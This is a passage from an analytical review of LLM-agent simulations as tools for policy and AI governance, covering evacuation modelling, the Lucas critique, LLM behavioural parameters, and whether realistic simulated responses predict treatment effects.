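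The researchers built the last version because of what they saw at the ceremony in May 2025. More than half of the people there were family or friends, and the worst crowding occurred near their seats as students went to find them. In the rebuilt simulation, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose each agent's destination and wrote the agents' messages to one another, while fixed rules moved them through the stadium.

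The team then tried responses to severe weather and a bomb threat, and measured how long it took for 80% of the agents to leave. In the severe weather scenario, opening an unused exit in the north-west corner cut this time by 23%, while moving the volunteers made little difference. A staff member suggested another exit behind the stage, but it performed worse in the simulation, and the team dropped the idea. The team adopted different procedures for different kinds of emergency, as well as training for volunteers to guide both distant and nearby groups when a threat affects one part of the stadium. The north-west exit went to a feasibility review.

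Li, Das and Shirado identify three features of this setting that made the simulation useful. The ceremony happens every year, so people can watch an ordinary exit and compare it with the simulated one. The team has the authority to change its own training and procedures. The team can also discuss results in practical terms, such as minutes and exits. The researchers expect similar conditions in hospitals that allocate beds and among transport operators that deal with regular disruptions, but not in national security strategy or the governance of online misinformation.

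Most proposals for AI laws lack these features too. There is no ordinary year of AI licensing to observe, and one office rarely controls all the relevant decisions. One of the directors at the university insisted that the team was changing its processes, not its policy, which had always been to protect life and property. For AI governance, the lesson probably applies best to a regulator's internal work. For example, an agency could simulate how its staff would handle a sudden increase in reports of AI accidents, after checking that the simulation reproduces an ordinary month.

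The check at the university also has a limit like the one Lucas described. The researchers observed people leaving a ceremony calmly, then used the simulation to study people fleeing a threat. The staff said the match with the ordinary exit "gives us some baseline trust", but fear may change how people behave. The finding about the north-west exit is still fairly credible because the stadium has the same aisles and exits in an emergency. However, the number of people who would go back for their relatives during a bomb threat is a guess generated by GPT-4.1.

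The project did not test whether the new procedures make anyone safer, or compare the simulation with a simpler way of prompting the same discussion. The staff did find their usual tabletop exercises frustrating because, they said, they have to imagine a "blank human" who behaves like everyone else. But some of their best insights came from noticing what the simulation lacked, such as families and wheelchair ramps, and a rough sketch of the stadium might have prompted some of the same comments.

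### What governments should require first

In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) propose three conditions that governments should meet before a simulation informs an important decision. They worry about accurate simulations as well as wrong ones. An accurate model of an evacuation can help planners find weak points, but it can also help an attacker maximize harm. An accurate model of how immigrants respond to policy could improve public services or make deportations more effective.

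The first condition is that governments should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings. Historical data about these groups partly reflect discrimination, so a close match with the data does not show that the simulation is right. Luo and colleagues want developers to calibrate these simulations with the communities themselves, check them against people's own accounts and disclose which differences within the group the model can't represent. If developers cannot do this, they should leave the group out, and the policy record should include a prominent statement that the results do not apply to that group.

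They also want the people whom the agents represent to help choose the scenarios, the assumptions about behaviour and the outcomes that count, and to have a formal opportunity to contest the interpretation. Showing these people the finished results isn't enough. The university project only partly meets this standard. It involved the planners closely, but its five main participants were all staff, while nearly all of its agents represented students and their families.

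The remaining condition is accountability. The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it. The party that commissions a simulation should not control its validation, and people affected by the decision should be able to challenge how the government used the simulation. Luo and colleagues suggest that developers publish this information in a report, update it whenever someone applies the simulation to a new problem, and include any failures.

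AI governance makes two of these conditions harder to apply. Luo and colleagues were considering communities with less power than the government that simulates them. Large AI companies have more power than such communities and a motive to exaggerate compliance costs, so letting them set the assumptions is risky. Regulators could ask companies for information but let others decide how to use it. Independence is also difficult because AI companies make the language models. Dave and colleagues ran their main experiments on Claude, which Anthropic develops, and one of their fictional companies is based on Anthropic. They repeated the experiments with GPT-5.5. A regulator should at least do the same before relying on a company's model to simulate that company's reaction to a law.

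### If decision-makers treat exploration as a forecast

The main objection to the exploratory view is that researchers do not control how others use their results. Luo and colleagues describe how an exploratory result could come to be treated as a forecast. Someone includes it in an official document with suitable caveats, later documents repeat the number without them, and eventually other modellers calibrate their own simulations to it. Legislators often lack the technical knowledge to question the assumptions, so the simulation replaces their judgement when it should inform it. This is an argument about how institutions behave, and Luo and colleagues do not measure how often results are misused in this way.

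The university project offers some evidence on both sides. The staff rejected the first version of the simulation because they could not check it, and they kept finding faults in later versions. But once they trusted it, they also used it to compare options. They abandoned the exit behind the stage because it performed worse in the simulation, so they were relying on a forecast of which exit was better. That decision may well have been right, but nobody tested the rejected exit outside the simulation. The staff were also experienced planners who knew the stadium and worked with the researchers for over a year, unlike a legislator who reads a two-page summary.

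A lobbyist could exploit the same weakness deliberately. Market shares in the simulated AI market vary so widely between runs that the lobbyist could find a run to support almost any story about monopoly. A single run includes memos, headlines and a sequence of events, which make it more persuasive than a range of outcomes, although it is much less informative. Publishing the full list of runs and the scenarios that the commissioning party chose would make such selection easier to detect.

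Warnings alone are weak protection against misreading, because people can leave them out when they quote the result. Publishing exploratory findings in a form that is hard to mistake for a forecast would be safer. People drafting a law can learn what to check from "Firms could avoid the law by splitting in two", but if they read "12% of simulated firms avoided the law", they may treat 12% as an estimate. Researchers still need to record the numbers so that others can reproduce the work, but a summary for legislators can leave them out.

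Exploratory findings are also safer to use when people can check them without relying on the simulation. Drafters can look for a reported loophole in the text of a law, engineers can inspect an exit, and an evaluator can compare its secret questions with its public ones. A claim that licensing would reduce AI accidents by a fifth can't be checked this way before the law takes effect, so calling it exploratory doesn't make it safer to use. These checks also cover only what the simulation found, so if no simulated firm finds a loophole, drafters still need lawyers and hostile readers to search for one.

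## Do learned models stay accurate when the policy rule changes?

In an artificial economy, unlike a real one, a researcher can change the policy rule, solve for everyone's new behaviour and know the right answer exactly. Two recent studies used such economies to test whether Lucas's central worry applies to neural networks trained on series of numbers, such as output and inflation. Neither study used language models playing roles, so the results are only indirect evidence about simulated AI companies.

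### A transformer trained on a simulated economy

In *Can a Transformer "Learn" Economic Relationships?*, Gupta and Imas simulated a New Keynesian economy and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the next period's output, inflation and interest rate. They then changed the economy's parameters to values that were not in the training data and compared the network's forecasts with the simulated outcomes over 50 periods. The forecasts nearly matched the outcomes, though the network slightly underestimated the most extreme peaks and falls.

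In a harder test, the researchers applied a single shock to monetary policy, firms' costs or the natural rate of interest, and traced the economy's response. The network usually predicted the sign of the initial response correctly and the size of the later response roughly correctly. In between, its predicted response oscillated and overshot, and sometimes changed sign. A central bank using such a network might correctly learn that a rate rise lowers inflation, but then prepare for a rebound that doesn't happen.

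Gupta and Imas also fitted a linear regression to past values of the same variables, much like the models Lucas criticised. Its mean squared error was about ten times as large as the transformer's, and it greatly overestimated the initial effect of a shock. They concluded that transformers weaken the critique in practice but do not eliminate it.

After readers commented, Gupta and Imas added a correction. Their comparison had been uneven because the transformer received the economy's parameters and current shocks as inputs, while the regression had only past data. They also conceded that standard statistical methods already fit this kind of economy well. They then gave the transformer only the observed variables and compared it with a Kalman filter, a standard method for inferring hidden conditions from data. The transformer's forecast errors were again much smaller than those of the method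 it was compared with.

The correction changes what the original result means. The parameters describe the economy, including how its central bank behaves, so the network in effect received the new rule as an input. It had presumably trained on many parameter settings, because a network can't learn the effect of an input that never varies. It was therefore like the analyst in the audit example who had seen the regulator announce several different audit rates, a case Lucas allowed for. The version that receives only observed variables can't detect a new rule until the rule has begun to affect the economy, so it could not forecast the effect of an announcement.

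### When a new rule moves the economy somewhere new

Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, built a larger test called DSGE-Gym with eight artificial economies, from small textbook models to a model of the European Central Bank with 230 variables. A learned model has to predict the next period's variables from the current value of every variable and the next period's random shocks. It does not receive the settings of the policy rule. Xu compared five learned models, from a linear regression to a transformer.

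Xu trained the models under one policy rule with ordinary shocks and measured their errors relative to how much each variable normally fluctuates. On new data of the same kind, the errors were about 0.004 to 0.08. When the shocks were five times as large, the errors of the transformer and two similar networks rose to between 3 and slightly over 4, while linear regression had an error of only 0.25 in the simplest economy. Because the policy rule stayed the same throughout, these results show that flexible networks extrapolate badly to larger shocks, but they don't show how the networks cope with a new policy.

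Xu also changed the rule while keeping the shocks ordinary. The table gives the transformer's errors in five of the economies.

| Economy | New policy | Error after training on the old rule only | Error after training on many rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic business-cycle model | Government spending rises by a quarter and its changes last longer | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| New Keynesian | Central bank responds twice as strongly to inflation and four times as strongly to output | 0.19 | 0.14 |
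| Job search | More generous unemployment benefits | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| Climate | A carbon tax | 6.91 | 0.31 |
| Firm entry | The cost of starting a firm falls by 30% | 15.11 | 0.30 |

The new rule did little harm to the network's accuracy in the New Keynesian economy, unlike in the others. Xu attributes this to the tougher central bank, which keeps the economy close to its normal state, where the network has plenty of training data. Cheaper entry, by contrast, raises the number of firms from about 8.7 to 12.4, and the training data included no economy with 12. An AI law could also move an industry outside the training data. For example, a network trained on years when a fifth of firms complied has no data on an industry where four fifths do.

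Lucas was concerned with changed expectations rather than unfamiliar conditions. The New Keynesian result suggests that changed expectations can be the smaller problem, which fits Rudebusch's finding that ordinary changes in monetary policy hardly shift the old relations. But an error of 0.19 is more than twice the largest error on familiar data, and it may make the network look more accurate than it is. Xu measures errors relative to the fluctuations under the old rule, and a tougher rule makes the economy fluctuate less, so there is less variation to predict.

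The last column shows Xu's remedy. A structural model can generate data for rules that nobody has tried, and Xu trained the same networks on such data without increasing the amount. Where the new rule moved the economy into new states, this cut errors by a factor of 10 to 280 according to Xu's summary, and by a factor of up to 670 in the firm-entry economy. The linear regression improved most, while the transformer's errors fell by a factor of about 10 to 50. In the climate economy, however, the wider training raised the transformer's errors under extreme shocks from 4.4 to 6.5.

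These gains don't show that the networks can handle an unfamiliar rule, because the wider training data covered the rules in the test. Xu acknowledges this and has not yet run a stricter test that leaves some rules out of training. It is also unclear whether the gains came from economic theory, since Xu did not compare the structural model with another way of producing equally varied data.

The remedy also requires a structural model that is right about how people behave. To generate such data for the audit example, someone would need to know firms' compliance costs, and with those they could calculate compliance directly. The approach makes more sense when combined with real data. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) describes a forecaster trained on both real US-style macroeconomic series and millions of artificial ones from a DSGE model. However, the paper tested it on ordinary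 forecasting through 2025, not on a rule change.

### Why the two studies differ

Gupta and Imas sound more optimistic than Xu mainly because they gave their network an easier task. Their first transformer was given the parameters and had probably been trained on many different settings, so it should be compared with Xu's networks after the wider training, which also did well. They tested it in a New Keynesian economy, where even Xu's narrowly trained networks stayed accurate under a new interest rate rule. They also claim success only for "nearby" policy changes.

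Gupta and Imas's test was more demanding in one respect, because it traced the whole response to a shock, whereas Xu scored predictions one period ahead. If a network builds each forecast on its previous one, small errors accumulate, which may have caused the oscillation. Xu's errors were low after the wider training, but they might therefore grow over 20 quarters.

The studies suggest that a learned model can handle a new rule if it has seen enough other rules and knows which one is in force. A language model's prompt includes the new rule, and its training text covers thousands of taxes, fines and regulations. But text about real laws mostly contains opinions, predictions and incomplete reports of what happened, whereas Xu's artificial data contain the correct response to every rule. Experiments can test whether language models have learned people's responses from such text, and several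 have measured the preferences and expectations those responses depend on.

### Loss aversion and patience

In a structural model, preferences are deep parameters. One of the best known is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. A common estimate for people is about 2.25, which means roughly that a person will risk losing $100 on a coin toss only if they could win at least $225.

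Language models seem to be less loss-averse than people. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, found loss-aversion coefficients between 1.12 and 1.90 in four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports estimates from 0.88 to 1.59. At 0.88, a loss counts for slightly less than a gain of the same size. A simulation with such agents would probably underestimate the difference between people's reactions to a fine and to losing an equally large subsidy they never expected to keep.

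Yee and Koh show that prompts can change this. When they described the agent as an investor who finds losses particularly painful, the value rose as high as 3.00, so an experimenter could presumably find wording that produces 2.25. But under Lucas's argument, the value must stay there when the policy changes, and the agent learns about the new policy through the same prompt, which could shift the value again. Yee and Koh propose checking that a parameter stays stable when the same description of the agent is used repeatedly. For policy work, researchers would have to measure it again after adding the new law to the prompt, which Yee and Koh did not do.

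The evidence on patience is more confusing. Psychologists often summarise how people discount future rewards with the formula

value today = amount / (1 + k × days of delay)

where a higher k means less patience. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gives k as 0.013 for people and between 0.0016 and 0.0025 for two small Qwen models, Gemini and Claude. By this formula, $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 today to a typical person and $80 to $86 to the models. Wang and colleagues, reviewing work on older models, had reported the opposite, that language models are less patient than people.

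*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) casts doubt on whether a single k describes the models. It varied the delay and the reward for waiting over a wide range, and found that for most models a larger reward did not consistently make waiting more likely. A questionnaire can produce an estimate of k even for a model whose choices elsewhere don't follow the formula. This would seriously undermine a simulation of Lucas's investment tax credit, or of a law whose fines begin in three years, because the results depend on how agents weigh present costs against future ones.

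Human behavior may also be the wrong standard for simulated companies. A firm that discounts at 10% a year values $100 in 100 days at about $97. The models come closer to that valuation than people do, but they still discount delayed money too heavily.

### What a language model expects of inflation

Even an agent with the right preferences will misjudge a new rule if it expects the wrong policy. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (Anesti, Hill and Joseph, 2025) compared GPT-3.5-turbo's expectations with those of British households in February 2023, when inflation was over 9%. The model's training data ended in September 2021, so it did not cover the surge. The researchers described each survey respondent to the model, added recent price increases for food, restaurants, energy and other goods, and asked the survey's questions.

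| Inflation rate | Households' average answer | GPT-3.5-turbo's average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 8.6% | 9.4% |
| In one year | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| In two years | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| In five years | 3.9% | 5.4% |

The model estimated current inflation quite well, but it could largely work that out from the prompt. Without the price information, its average answer was only 2.7%. Households also expected inflation to fall much further over the following years than the model did. The Bank of England has a 2% target, so the survey partly measures how far people expect the central bank to get inflation back under control, and a policy simulation needs those expectations.

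Such an error can put a simulated economy in a slump when the real one is not. In the Phillips curve example, output above trend was 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation). If inflation two years later is 4%, output is 0.1% above trend with the households' expectation of 3.8%, but 0.8% below trend with the model's 5.6%.

Anesti and colleagues also found almost no match between individual respondents and their simulated counterparts, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.07. The averages can still be useful, but the model can't accurately predict which households expect more inflation than others. GPT-3.5-turbo is old, and newer models may do better on the longer horizons. But when the researchers left out the price information and tried later OpenAI models, the average answer for current inflation rose by about 3 percentage points for each year later a model was released, even among models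 with the same official knowledge cut-off. An experimenter who upgrades to a newer model may therefore change the agents' expectations without noticing.

### Tests against real households

*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, October 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It turns six large US household surveys into 32 prediction tasks. In 14 of them, something outside the household's control changes, such as a tax rebate in 2001, a stimulus payment in 2008, a change in how long unemployment benefits last, or a lost job. The language model receives the household's background, its past behaviour and the state of the economy, and predicts what the household did next.

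On the numerical tasks of this kind, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had errors 13.6% smaller than a forecast that households would not respond at all, compared with 9.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 8.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These gains are real but modest. Gradient-boosted trees, a standard statistical method, reduced the error by about 21%, but Huang and colleagues had trained them on other households' responses to the same events, and a government considering a new policy has no such data. The language models did about as well on survey data released after their training ended, so they probably had not memorized the answers.

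The models tended to predict stronger responses than households reported. In one task, households were asked what share of a permanent 10% rise in income they would spend or donate. The median household answered 5%, while three leading models predicted 30% to 40%. A stimulus simulated with such agents would look far more effective than it is. In another task, the models predicted too little change. About half of the unemployed workers were no longer unemployed a month later, but the models predicted continued unemployment for 94% to 100% of them.

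Huang and colleagues trained small open models on the ordinary tasks and report that the improvement carried over to the policy tasks. With training and averaging over 16 predictions, the error of the smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, fell from 1.43 to 1.13 times that of the no-response forecast, so assuming that policy has no effect would still have been more accurate.

A model that forecasts well can still mispredict the effect of a policy change, as Lucas warned, and can even get the sign wrong. *S$^2$-MAS* (2026) simulated Chinese households with and without a policy that included extra income. One of its trained models predicted annual consumption well, but its simulated households consumed less when they received the extra income.

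Agents can also respond in the right direction but too abruptly. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, used language models to repeat a field experiment in which applicants to a call centre chose between a standard office job and a more flexible one at different wages. As the wage gap changed, people moved gradually from one job to the other because they valued flexibility differently, whereas the language models switched abruptly. A simulation with such agents would show most small changes in a fine having no effect and one particular change altering behaviour across the industry.

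Saxena and colleagues had more success with decision models, a newer type of AI that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The best of these reproduced the gradual shift, and they were about ten times as fast as the fastest language model. The researchers present agents like these as a response to the Lucas critique. However, their experiment varied wages, not a policy rule, and applicants didn't have to form expectations about what an authority would do next.

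Most of HouseholdBench has the same limitation. A one-off rebate is an action taken under existing rules, and a lost job is not a policy. Longer unemployment benefits come closer to a new rule, but the benchmark does not separate households that understood the change from those that had not heard of it. None of these studies fits agents to people's behaviour under one rule, announces a new rule to both the agents and the people, and compares how much each group's behaviour changes.

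### An experiment that would settle the point

Researchers could run the audit example as a game played for money. Each of 1,600 participants manages a firm whose compliance cost is drawn at random between $0 and $10, and pays a $20 fine if an audit finds that they skipped the safety tests. For ten rounds, the audit rate varies around 10% without notice. The researchers then randomly divide the participants into four equal groups.

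| Group | Announcement before round 11 | Audit rate from round 11 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | None | About 10% |
| Small change | "15% from now on" | 15% |
| Large change | "40% from now on" | 40% |
| Large surprise | None | 40% |

Language model agents play the same ten rounds. The researchers may use only those rounds to adjust the prompts until the agents behave like the participants. They then give the agents the announcements and publish the agents' predicted choices before any participant plays round 11. With 400 people in each group, the difference in compliance between two groups would have a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large error in the agents' predictions.

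Participants who only want to maximise their expected earnings would raise compliance from 20% to 30% after the small announcement and to 80% after the large one. Real participants will probably differ, because some dislike risk and some feel they should obey the law, so an agent can't get the right answer by arithmetic alone. The large surprise should make no difference in round 11, since nobody knows about it yet. The following rounds would show how quickly people work out that the rule has changed, and whether agents take as long.

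The agents should be compared with simpler forecasts, such as a line fitted to the first ten rounds and the structural model from the audit example. If the agents match people for ten rounds but then mispredict how people respond to the large announced change, the critique applies to them. If they predict that response better than the structural model does, and still do so with other language models and wordings, the critique does not apply to them in this setting.

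Audits are common in training text, and Xu's networks failed worst on inputs unlike their training data. The study should therefore also test an unusual rule, such as one under which the regulator audits a firm only if a competitor pays for the audit. An agent that has learned how people respond to incentives should handle this rule about as well as the 40% rate.

Every participant and agent in the game is given their costs, so the game can't test whether a language model would estimate real firms' costs correctly. That would take a field experiment. An agency that inspects thousands of businesses could announce new inspection rates to randomly chosen ones, after researchers had registered the agents' predictions. Horton's study used similar random assignment to set minimum wages in an online labour market. There are too few leading AI developers to run such an experiment on AI audits, so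 the evidence would have to come from an area such as food hygiene or workplace safety.

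## Does resembling people mean predicting how a policy changes them?

Researchers usually check a simulation by comparing the agents' answers with those of real people in the same situation. A close match is called response realism. A policymaker needs to know the treatment effect, which is the difference between how people respond with the policy and without it. A simulation can match people's responses fairly well in both situations and still get the difference wrong.

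Suppose a regulator's reminder letters raise compliance with a safety law from 50% to 54%, and researchers try to reproduce that increase in two simulations.

| | Compliance without letters | Compliance with letters | Effect of letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real firms | 50% | 54% | +4 points |
| Simulation A | 47% | 57% | +10 points |
| Simulation B | 30% | 34% | +4 points |

Simulation A is never more than 3 points off, but it makes the letters look two and a half times as effective as they are. Simulation B is 20 points too low in both columns and gets the effect exactly right, because

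error in the effect = error with the policy − error without the policy

and two equal errors cancel. A check against present behaviour covers only the column without letters, so it can't show whether the errors are equal.

Checks on individuals are even less informative. Whether a firm complies depends mostly on the firm, so a model that can tell careful firms from careless ones will score well even if it ignores the letters. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this using the average squared error of predicted probabilities. Always answering 50% about an event that happens half the time gives a score of 0.25, and a treatment effect of 5 percentage points changes that score by only about 0.002.

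### Climate messages in 62 countries

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured both kinds of accuracy on the same simulated people. They used an experiment in which 59,508 participants from 62 countries received either no intervention or one of 11 climate interventions, such as reading about the scientific consensus or writing a letter to a future generation. The experiment recorded belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, measured by a task in which participants could work to have up to eight trees planted. Li and Ji put all three on a scale from 0 to 100.

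Li and Ji gave GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku each real participant's profile, including age, education, household appliances and political views, followed by the text of any intervention. The models then predicted that person's answers. For comparison, the researchers fitted two simple regressions to the same kind of background information.

| Average error, in points | Language models | Regressions | Ratio of averages |
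|---|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 | 1.07 |
| Treatment effects | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 | 2.10 |

The regressions had an advantage because Li and Ji fitted them separately to people in each condition, using data on how other participants had responded to every intervention. No government has such data on an untried policy, so the table gives little reason to replace language models with regressions. But someone who compared only individual answers would have rated the two methods about equal and missed a twofold difference in how accurately they predicted the interventions' effects.

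A researcher with no experimental results usually chooses the prompt that best reproduces answers people have already given. Li and Ji imitated this choice using 5,093 participants who had received no intervention. For all three language models, the prompt with the lowest individual errors described six similar people from the same country and included their real answers. Yet this prompt increased the treatment-effect error in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in effects on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

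Another prompt had the model first infer the person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation, following a psychological theory of environmental behaviour. This reduced the treatment-effect error in 8 of the 9 combinations, which fits Manning and Horton's success with theory-based prompts in games. But it lowered individual errors in some combinations and raised them in others, so the usual check of individual errors would not reliably have picked this prompt.

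Realism was no better a guide to where the simulation could be trusted. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10. For GPT-4o-mini, three countries were among both the ten with the most realistic answers and the ten with the most accurate effects, when chance alone would produce one or two. Li and Ji also found no consistent relationship in two smaller climate experiments, covering 12 and 27 countries.

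### Why actions came out worse than attitudes

When predicting individuals, the language models were off by around 15 to 18 points on belief and policy support but by 41 to 43 points on action. Their errors in predicting treatment effects were also largest for action. Among the real participants, belief and action had a correlation of 0.11, so people convinced of climate change worked hardly any harder for the trees than people who were not. Among the simulated participants, the correlation was 0.39 with the ordinary prompt and 0.75 with the theory-based one. The models seem to predict people's actions from their beliefs, so a message that changes simulated beliefs tends to change simulated actions too.

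Li and Ji tested this by rewriting three of the interventions to argue against climate action. GPT-4o-mini's predicted effects on belief and policy support generally fell, as they should, but its predicted effects on action moved in no consistent direction. Li and Ji then told the model that behaviour usually changes less, and more slowly, than attitudes. The error in its predicted effect on action fell by 2 points for one intervention, hardly changed for another and rose by 8 points for the third.

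The link between belief and action can't be the whole explanation, because the theory-based prompt had the tightest link and also the most accurate effects overall. Li and Ji suspect that the models also lack knowledge of how a particular intervention changes behaviour, especially when it relies on personal experience that people rarely write down.

Simulated AI companies could have the same fault. An agent that has learned mostly from companies' public statements in favour of safety testing may comply too readily.

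### Results with 2026 models

Li and Ji used small models, two of them from 2024, and did not train them further. Newer and larger models get the direction of most effects right but still estimate effect sizes poorly.

In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, play the participants in 15 social science experiments. All four models got the direction of the effect right in roughly 79% to 83% of 42 comparisons. The researchers measured the size of each effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation of individual answers within them. On average, the three leading models were off by between 1.25 and 3.9 in d, and Qwen was off by 0.8, a value psychologists conventionally call a large effect.

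Much of this error may come from too little variety among the simulated people. If a message moves real answers by 4 points and their standard deviation is 20, d is 0.2. If it moves simulated answers by the same 4 points but their standard deviation is 2, d is 2. Other studies have found similar uniformity. Smith's (2026) report for the Pew Research Center, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that simulated survey respondents portray some opinions as nearly universal. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) analysed a large collection of experiments and found that the language model used a narrower range of answers than people did on 95% of the questions. A simulation with this fault might still correctly estimate an average change in points, but not how many firms a higher fine would bring into compliance, as in the audit example.

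However, lack of variety can't explain every exaggerated effect. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) measured simulated effects against the spread of real people's answers, so a narrow spread in the simulated answers couldn't inflate them. News stories with different slants moved real people's opinions by 0.10 standard deviations on average. They moved the opinions of simulated people with ordinary demographic profiles, played by a Qwen model, by 0.64, and a more elaborate method of building profiles reduced this only to between 0.39 and 0.48.

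Models can also react too little. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 on two experiments that told people how many others in their country care about climate change. The information changed people's beliefs about social norms by 0.351 standard deviations, but simulated people's by only 0.065. Because some simulations overreact and others underreact, dividing every effect by the same number can't correct them all.

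Further training on human data helps, at least with familiar kinds of experiment. Ye and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 63 other experiments, along with questionnaires and personal writing. The resulting model, Chiron, got the direction right in 90% of comparisons and reduced the average error in d to 0.22. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported gains from training on individual responses to past experiments. An AI law would differ much more from the training data than one survey experiment differs from another.

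### Predicting the results of experiments

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence in favour of simulations. The researchers collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants, and had GPT-4 answer as the participants in each condition. The simulated effects correlated with the actual effects at 0.85, and GPT-4's simulated answers predicted the effects at least as well as human forecasters.

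*Nature* published a revised version in 2026, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues' *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. The correlation between predicted and actual effects remained high for studies that weren't public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't simply recalling results. The correlation was lower, but similar to that of expert forecasters, for 606 effects from 15 megastudies (large experiments that test many interventions at once).

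These results are compatible with Li and Ji's. Hewitt and colleagues compared simulated effects directly with real ones, which is the right check, while Li and Ji asked whether realistic answers can substitute for that check. Predictions can also correlate highly with real effects and still have large errors. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a simulation predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect although every prediction is three times the real effect. GPT-4's predictions were systematically too large. Someone could use them to choose the best of several messages, but not to decide whether that message is worth its cost.

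Shao and colleagues reanalysed 156 of these effects and found that small effects are easy to match by accident. They counted a prediction as a match if they could be statistically confident that it was within 0.2 standard deviations of the human effect. GPT-4 matched 58 effects, while a forecast of no effect in every experiment would have matched 72.

The same analysis also shows that GPT-4 could predict some of the interventions' effects. It matched 16 effects that the no-effect forecast missed, whereas a simulation that ignored the interventions would have matched fewer than two. Shao and colleagues then shrank GPT-4's predictions by a factor estimated from the other experiments. This correction reduced the predictions' squared error from 10% below that of the no-effect forecast to 66% below. Where many similar experiments exist, researchers can therefore use them to remove much of the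 exaggeration.

Evidence from other settings is also fairly encouraging about whether language models can predict the direction of an effect. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, found that simulated participants recovered the direction of effects in three foreign-policy experiments, some of which involved group decisions. They recommend using such simulations to choose which treatments to test on people. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, had language models predict the outcomes of 276 published field experiments, which measure real-world behaviour rather than survey answers. A review in *Simulating Public Opinion* describes 319 field experiments for which GPT-4 chose the right outcome about 78% of the time, but it did worse on studies of gender and on those outside Western countries.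 GPT-4 may have read some of these studies in training.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, largely avoided that problem by using papers released after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 such papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, and its mean squared error was 47% lower than from predicting no effect and 39% lower than from predicting the average effect in the other papers. Its uncertainty estimates were also reasonably accurate, as were those of four of the other five models Vivalt tested. These five models gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and the ranges did so 75% to 83% of the time.

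These results are much better than most simulations achieve, but Vivalt had the models forecast each effect directly from the study's plan, without simulating participants. The models could therefore use knowledge of effect sizes in similar trials, which an agent playing one participant can't easily do. *Bias Cascade* (2026) even fed a language model's own answer about the expected effect back into the simulation, and the simulated effects did not improve significantly.

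Anyone who simulates an AI policy should therefore also ask the model for a direct forecast, which takes little extra work, and investigate if the simulation and the forecast disagree. The Lucas critique still applies to direct forecasts. Nearly all of Vivalt's papers report randomised trials with detailed plans, and a model has far fewer precedents to draw on for an AI licensing law.

### Simulations fitted to observed behaviour

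Researchers can also adjust a simulation until it reproduces what people did under past policies. Koaik and colleagues did this for lockdowns in the United Arab Emirates, fitting their simulation to mobility data from April 2020 to March 2021 and testing it on data from October 2021 onwards. The simulation's average error was 20.7% lower than that of a standard statistical method.

That figure comes from only ten dates, and the simulation's whole advantage came from workplaces, where its error was about 8 percentage points and the statistical method's was 70. The simulation did worse in three of the six categories of place, and its average error across the five categories other than workplaces was 18% larger than the statistical method's.

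The way Koaik and colleagues fitted the simulation also limits what it can show about a policy's effect. For each category of place, they used

predicted change in mobility = α × simulated probability + β

and chose α and β to match the data. When they compare two policies, β drops out, so the estimated effect is α times the change in the simulated probability. The value of α comes from a period when strict rules and fear of infection often rose together. If people stayed at home partly out of fear, the fitted simulation can attribute some of that to the rules and still match the data well.

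Batistoni and colleagues could check for such errors because they used two randomised trials, in Sweden and rural Ghana, of ways to encourage COVID-19 vaccination. They trained four open models on a pilot sample of 20% of each trial and tested them on another 60%. The simulated participants closely resembled the real ones, with more than 80% of simulated vaccination rates falling within sampling error of the actual rates.

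The models predicted the treatment effects poorly. Among the Swedish participants used for testing, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. In the pilot, the difference was only 1.6 points, and the models trained on the pilot alone predicted 1.6 to 2.8 because they had also learned its random error. Over all five Swedish treatments, they were no more accurate than a forecast of no effect, though most of the effects were so small compared with sampling noise that even a good model would have had trouble doing clearly better. Models trained on other vaccination studies instead of the pilot did worse, predicting effects from −5 to 45 points for the same payment.

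### Correcting a simulation with a human sample

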